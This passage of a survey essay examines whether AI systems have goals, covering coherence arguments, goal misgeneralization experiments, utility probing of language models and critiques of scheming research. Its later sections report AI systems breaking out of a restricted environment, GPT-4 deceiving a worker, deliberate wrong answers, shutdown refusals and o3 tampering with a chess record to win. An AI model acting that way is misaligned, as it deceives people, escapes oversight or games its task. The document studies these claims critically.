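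A year later, Shah wrote that people will probably build goal-directed agents, and that his post only limits which arguments can support the worry that AI is dangerous. He did not conclude that AI is safe. A critical reviewer agreed with the mathematics but thought Shah had misread the writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky that he linked to. On the reviewer's reading, Yudkowsky claimed that an agent that already has goals must maximize expected utility, and Shah's objection does not refute that claim.

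### Pressure from inside

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behavior fits some utility function but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. She mainly argues that an agent can look coherent from outside while its actual preferences conflict. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 a week by agreeing to use the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes.

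An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it instead cares about gym access and money, and weighs them differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money that it wants. That gives it a reason to change if it can detect the problem. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competitors that waste less may do better.

Grace thinks the changes would make the agent more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes demands fifteen will probably settle on a rate of around twelve, rather than come to value the exact sequence of trades it has already made. And an agent that stops working against itself will usually push harder toward what it wants, much as a company gets further with one chief executive than with three who keep reversing one another's policies.

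The weak point is the idea of an actual preference. If we can find out what an agent prefers only by watching it, Shah's construction applies again, and the assistant wanted that sequence of deals after all. Grace answers by imagining two cars, each standing in a driveway with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off once the argument is over. The example is convincing because we know that couples consist of people with wants, but for a machine, someone would have to find the conflicting parts.

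Grace says she doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. She also doubts that coherence arguments apply to a creature with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. That describes Yvain's robot, which would be under no pressure to change however many holograms it shot. But its owners at the Department of Homeland Security would have a reason to change it, and they might replace it with something that recognizes projectors.

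### An egg and a wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step in the coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he found that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI safety proves that an agent must either fit a utility function or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not deal with such strategies. Some betting arguments do, but they concern an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem also deals with them, but it assumes that the agent can compare all its options and ranks them consistently.

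Thornley focuses on the assumption that an agent can compare any two options, which decision theorists call completeness. A woman might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it, but the egg and the album may be too different for a dollar to change her preference. Her preferences then have a gap, and no utility function fits them. The function would have to assign the album the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

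A trader could exploit her, but her preferences don't force her to let him. Suppose she has the egg and the dollar. The trader offers her the album for both, then offers her the egg alone for the album. She has no reason to refuse either offer, and if she accepts both, she loses a dollar. Thornley gives her a simple rule that prevents the loss, which is never to choose something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg with the dollar, she won't take the egg alone, so she keeps the album.

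Thornley proves that the rule never forces her to act against her preferences if she knows in advance what the trader will offer, can plan ahead, and is consistent about the things she does prefer. So an advanced AI could have gaps in its preferences, and fit no utility function over its options, without ever losing money in this way.

This is compatible with Shah's claim that every agent fits a utility function, though the two seem to conflict. Shah's function gives a point to whatever the woman does, so it fits her actions, including her refusal of the last trade, but it doesn't assign consistent numbers to the egg, the album and the dollar.

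One commenter thought Thornley's title was wrong, and wanted a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of showing that such agents can be exploited. That may ask too much, since Thornley only has to show that the usual arguments fail to rule out gaps in an advanced AI's preferences, not that it will have them. The objection has more force against anyone who treats his argument as a forecast, because the rule shows what an AI could do, not what training will produce.

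### Training that grades outcomes

In a more recent exchange under Shah's post, one commenter complained that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI systems in environments where they are scored on later outcomes, the commenter argued. A strategy of trading in circles and losing pennies scores worse, so training removes it, just as evolution removed most such behavior from animals. A system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference too. As evidence, the commenter cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which AI systems had hacked their way out of a restricted environment. In the commenter's view, the systems would have been too incoherent to do this if training produced arbitrary preferences.

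The respondent called this a good argument, and exactly the kind Shah had asked for. The case for dangerous AI requires a reason to think that the machine cares about outcomes, and then a reason to think that a capable machine of that kind would be dangerous. Training can provide the first reason, though coherence does not. The respondent's example was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The respondent strongly expected powerful future AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought that the lack of a theorem guaranteeing this left an important opening for people trying to design safer systems.

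Another participant still thought Shah's title was false and had misled many people, but said the post made a valid point apart from its title. A defender answered that an agent may be satisfying its preferences perfectly even if they are not about future outcomes, and asked who we are to call it incoherent.

The reply seems right about the logic, and the complaint is right that training matters more than the theorems for predicting real systems. But a high score on outcomes does not show that a system represents those outcomes. Yvain's robot would score very well if trainers counted the blue objects it destroyed in rooms without projectors or lenses. If they added rooms with projectors, training would favor a robot that shot the projectors too, but the trainers could not tell from the score alone whether it had learned to reduce the amount of blue or had learned a second rule about gray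 boxes.

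## Tests for goals in trained AI systems

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong imagined a version of Yvain's robot that had been trained with a reward for blasting blue objects, rather than programmed by hand. Such a robot looks like a machine that people designed to minimize blue, though not very well.

This makes Yvain's argument much harder to check. He knew that the original robot had no variable for the number of blue objects, because he knew its code. Training instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the network has a goal. The reward doesn't settle the matter either. In Armstrong's story the blue things are cancer cells that surgeons have dyed. A robot that shoots at blue would earn nearly the same reward in training as one that tries to destroy cancer. Their behavior differs only when some of the dye floats free or a healthy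 cell turns blue. (Armstrong wanted a robot that would notice this and ask its programmers which goal they meant, but he thought someone would have to design it to do so.)

Researchers therefore have to test trained systems in settings that training did not cover, or look inside them. Some tests check whether a system's choices are consistent, and some look for an internal state that represents the result the system is pursuing. Others measure only whether describing the system as having a goal helps people predict its behavior.

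### Agents that look for crosses and rings

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new setting but uses that competence to reach a result its trainers did not intend. For example, an agent that always found cheese in the top right corner of its training mazes may navigate skillfully to that corner in a new maze and ignore cheese placed elsewhere.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. Their agents were small neural networks that moved through eight-by-eight mazes toward an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one goal object, and another 96 trained on one and then a second. Each maze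 contained only the current goal, so the agents never had to choose between objects during training.

Brown and Young then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, over 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a color or shape that no agent had met before. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, the researchers gave every object a score s and assumed that

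P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each of the remaining pairs. About 90 percent of these predictions were correct. Rohin Shah's construction, which gives a point to whatever a program does, could not have produced these predictions.

The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, but this consistency does not show that the agents represented a goal. If Yvain's robot always fired at the bluest thing in view, its choices would fit a set of scores just as well.

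Agents with two goals also kept some of what they had learned from the first. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each color and each shape has a value, and an object's score is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the goal's color and shape until its score reaches a fixed level. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this level is 6, that all values start at 0, and that colors and shapes gain value equally fast. Training on red crosses brings both red and cross to 3. If the next goal is a black cross, its score starts at 3 because the agent already values crosses, and black and cross share the missing 3 points:

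| Feature | Value after training on red crosses | Value after further training on black crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 3 | 4.5 |
| Red | 3 | 3 |
| Black | 0 | 1.5 |

A red cross now scores 7.5 and a black one 6, even though the agent was most recently trained on black crosses. By the formula above, the agent will choose the red cross about 82 percent of the time.

In the full model, shapes can also gain value faster than colors, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 settings to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The model predicted their choices better than the alternatives, and even a version fitted only to agents with one goal could predict the choices of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, and all the results come from one kind of network in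 one kind of maze. The model is a useful description of the agents, but it doesn't show that they represent these values, because the values were inferred only from the agents' behavior.

### Lives, paintings and a neutral option

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of them, asked each model which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They repeated the questions with the options swapped.

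Because a model's answers vary, each outcome x received an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

For instance, if the averages are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, the model picks x about 84 percent of the time.

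Utility functions of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

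This is evidence that the models' stated choices are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models represent utilities internally. They trained probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. The probes were more accurate for larger models. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that information may not affect what the model does. The models also didn't have to act on their answers, so the results don't show that they are utility-maximizers.

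In their best-known finding, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived this ratio by combining the model's answers about different numbers of people.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" every time.

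The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o has no leaning. A person may sincerely say that all lives are equal and still lean one way when forced to choose, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. But a rate of ten to one suggests more than a way of breaking ties, and we shouldn't assume that a rate measured when GPT-4o must pick a side also describes its choices when it can stay neutral. Khan and colleagues retested only this finding, on one model and with a simpler calculation of preferences, so the claim about larger models still stands.

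Their other experiments cast more doubt on the idea that language models have stable preferences. They gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the option's text. This often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues had averaged over both orders of their options, which keeps order from biasing the fitted utilities, but the model's individual choices can still depend on order.

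### Reading a map from inside the model

When a system fails to reach a goal, an observer often can't tell whether it lacks the goal or, like Wei Dai's planning robot, has a poor picture of the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases by comparing a model's actions with information decoded from inside it.

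In one test, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move to a goal square through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It was given the full grid as text. On the smallest grids, 97 percent of its moves were the best possible, compared with 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

The model also handled intermediate steps. When a locked door blocked the path, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a learned response of the kind Yvain described interfered with otherwise goal-directed behavior.

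The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The decoded maps had only about 70 percent of the squares correct, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one can be right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

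Another probe, meant to decode the model's plans, correctly predicted the model's next move 66 percent of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25 percent for a random guess. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves correctly was about 7 percent, low but far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing for a represented goal, but its evidence that the representation guides the model's actions is weak. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer of the network. Replacing the activity in a single layer had no effect, even though the probes could read a map there. The goal also came from the instructions, so at most the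 experiment shows that one model represents a goal someone has just given it. It does not show whether training leaves models with goals of their own.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

Much of the worry about AI assumes that a very intelligent system will pursue one goal consistently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned this in his essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He recruited 14 scientists and had some of them list 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. One group of the others ranked the list by intelligence, and another ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explains the behavior. Within each category, the entities that the first group considered smarter seemed less coherent to the second.

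Sohl-Dickstein admits that this is evidence about how a few scientists see things. They agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He adds that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and may seem less so only because we understand fewer of their actions.

He and his colleagues later replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

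error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, while variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all the error comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

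The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led models to reason for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were again more incoherent, though about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy.

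Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected that, under the paper's measure, a model with tiny but scattered errors counts as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. One of the researchers conceded in the comments that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured. Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper, arguing that it concerns what failures will look like, which is separate from the overall error rate.

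The larger difficulty is inferring goals from bias. Hägele and colleagues describe errors that come mainly from bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But Yvain's robot makes the same mistake every time it meets the hologram. If we score it on removing blue, all of its error is bias, though it may be pursuing nothing. Inconsistent errors don't rule out a goal either, since someone who desperately wants to win at chess can lose in a different way every time. The experiments measure how consistent a model's failures are, not whether the model represents a goal.

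The researchers also chose tasks in which the training target seemed to match what people wanted. Where the two differ, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Armstrong's robot is an example of such a mismatch, because its trainers wanted it to destroy cancer but rewarded it for shooting blue things.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such test can measure goals objectively. One definition they criticize, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, counts a mouse as directed toward cheese to the extent that "it is maximizing cheese" predicts its movements. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and that all three goals predict the same path in a maze with one piece. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures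 how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

They think looking inside a system does not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with no representation of cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance.

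The experiment is weak evidence, because those numbers determine what each network does. Anyone could find out which task a network had learned by running it on a few examples, so the program's failure shows only that it was bad at interpreting the numbers. The argument about cheese is stronger, but experimenters can often tell apart goals that look alike. If they swap the piece of cheese for another, or feed the mouse first, the three goals predict different behavior. The choice of which goals to compare always depends on the observer, but once it is made, which of them better predicts the mouse's behavior is a question of fact.

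*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, focuses more on how researchers gather evidence. It examines claims that AI systems scheme, meaning they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which delighted her trainers. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, until he recorded every session and analyzed the videos. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and his trainers had been prompting him without realizing it.

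Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers take the intentional stance just as readily, and often omit the comparisons that would correct them. For example, a well-known report described GPT-4 hiring a worker online and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers on purpose after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions.

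Summerfield and colleagues also propose a useful control for some shutdown experiments, in which experimenters tell a model to finish its task at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report any refusal as resistance. The control would create the same conflict with desserts, by telling a model to recommend one and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, the refusals probably reflect conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive. A model that ignores a shutdown command for that reason would still be a problem. The researchers do not rule out scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

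Descriptions in terms of goals can survive this criticism when they predict something new. Brown and Young's scores predicted choices between objects that the agents had never seen together. They also revealed preferences that a list of the agents' responses in training would have missed. An agent that always reaches the black cross when nothing else is in the maze may look perfectly trained, because its preference for red crosses appears only when it has a choice. Good behavior under testing can likewise hide some other goal that it serves, which is one reason Arghal and colleagues give for examining a system's internals.

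Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study that shows how attributing a goal to an AI system could help predict its behavior. Researchers had OpenAI's model o3 play chess against a very strong program, and o3 tried to rewrite the record of the board in 74 percent of games. Someone with only a list of o3's responses would expect protecting that record to stop the cheating. But if o3 is trying to win by any available means, we should expect it to look for another way to cheat, perhaps by tampering with the opposing program. Researchers could test this by locking the record, leaving other ways to cheat open, and watching what o3 does.
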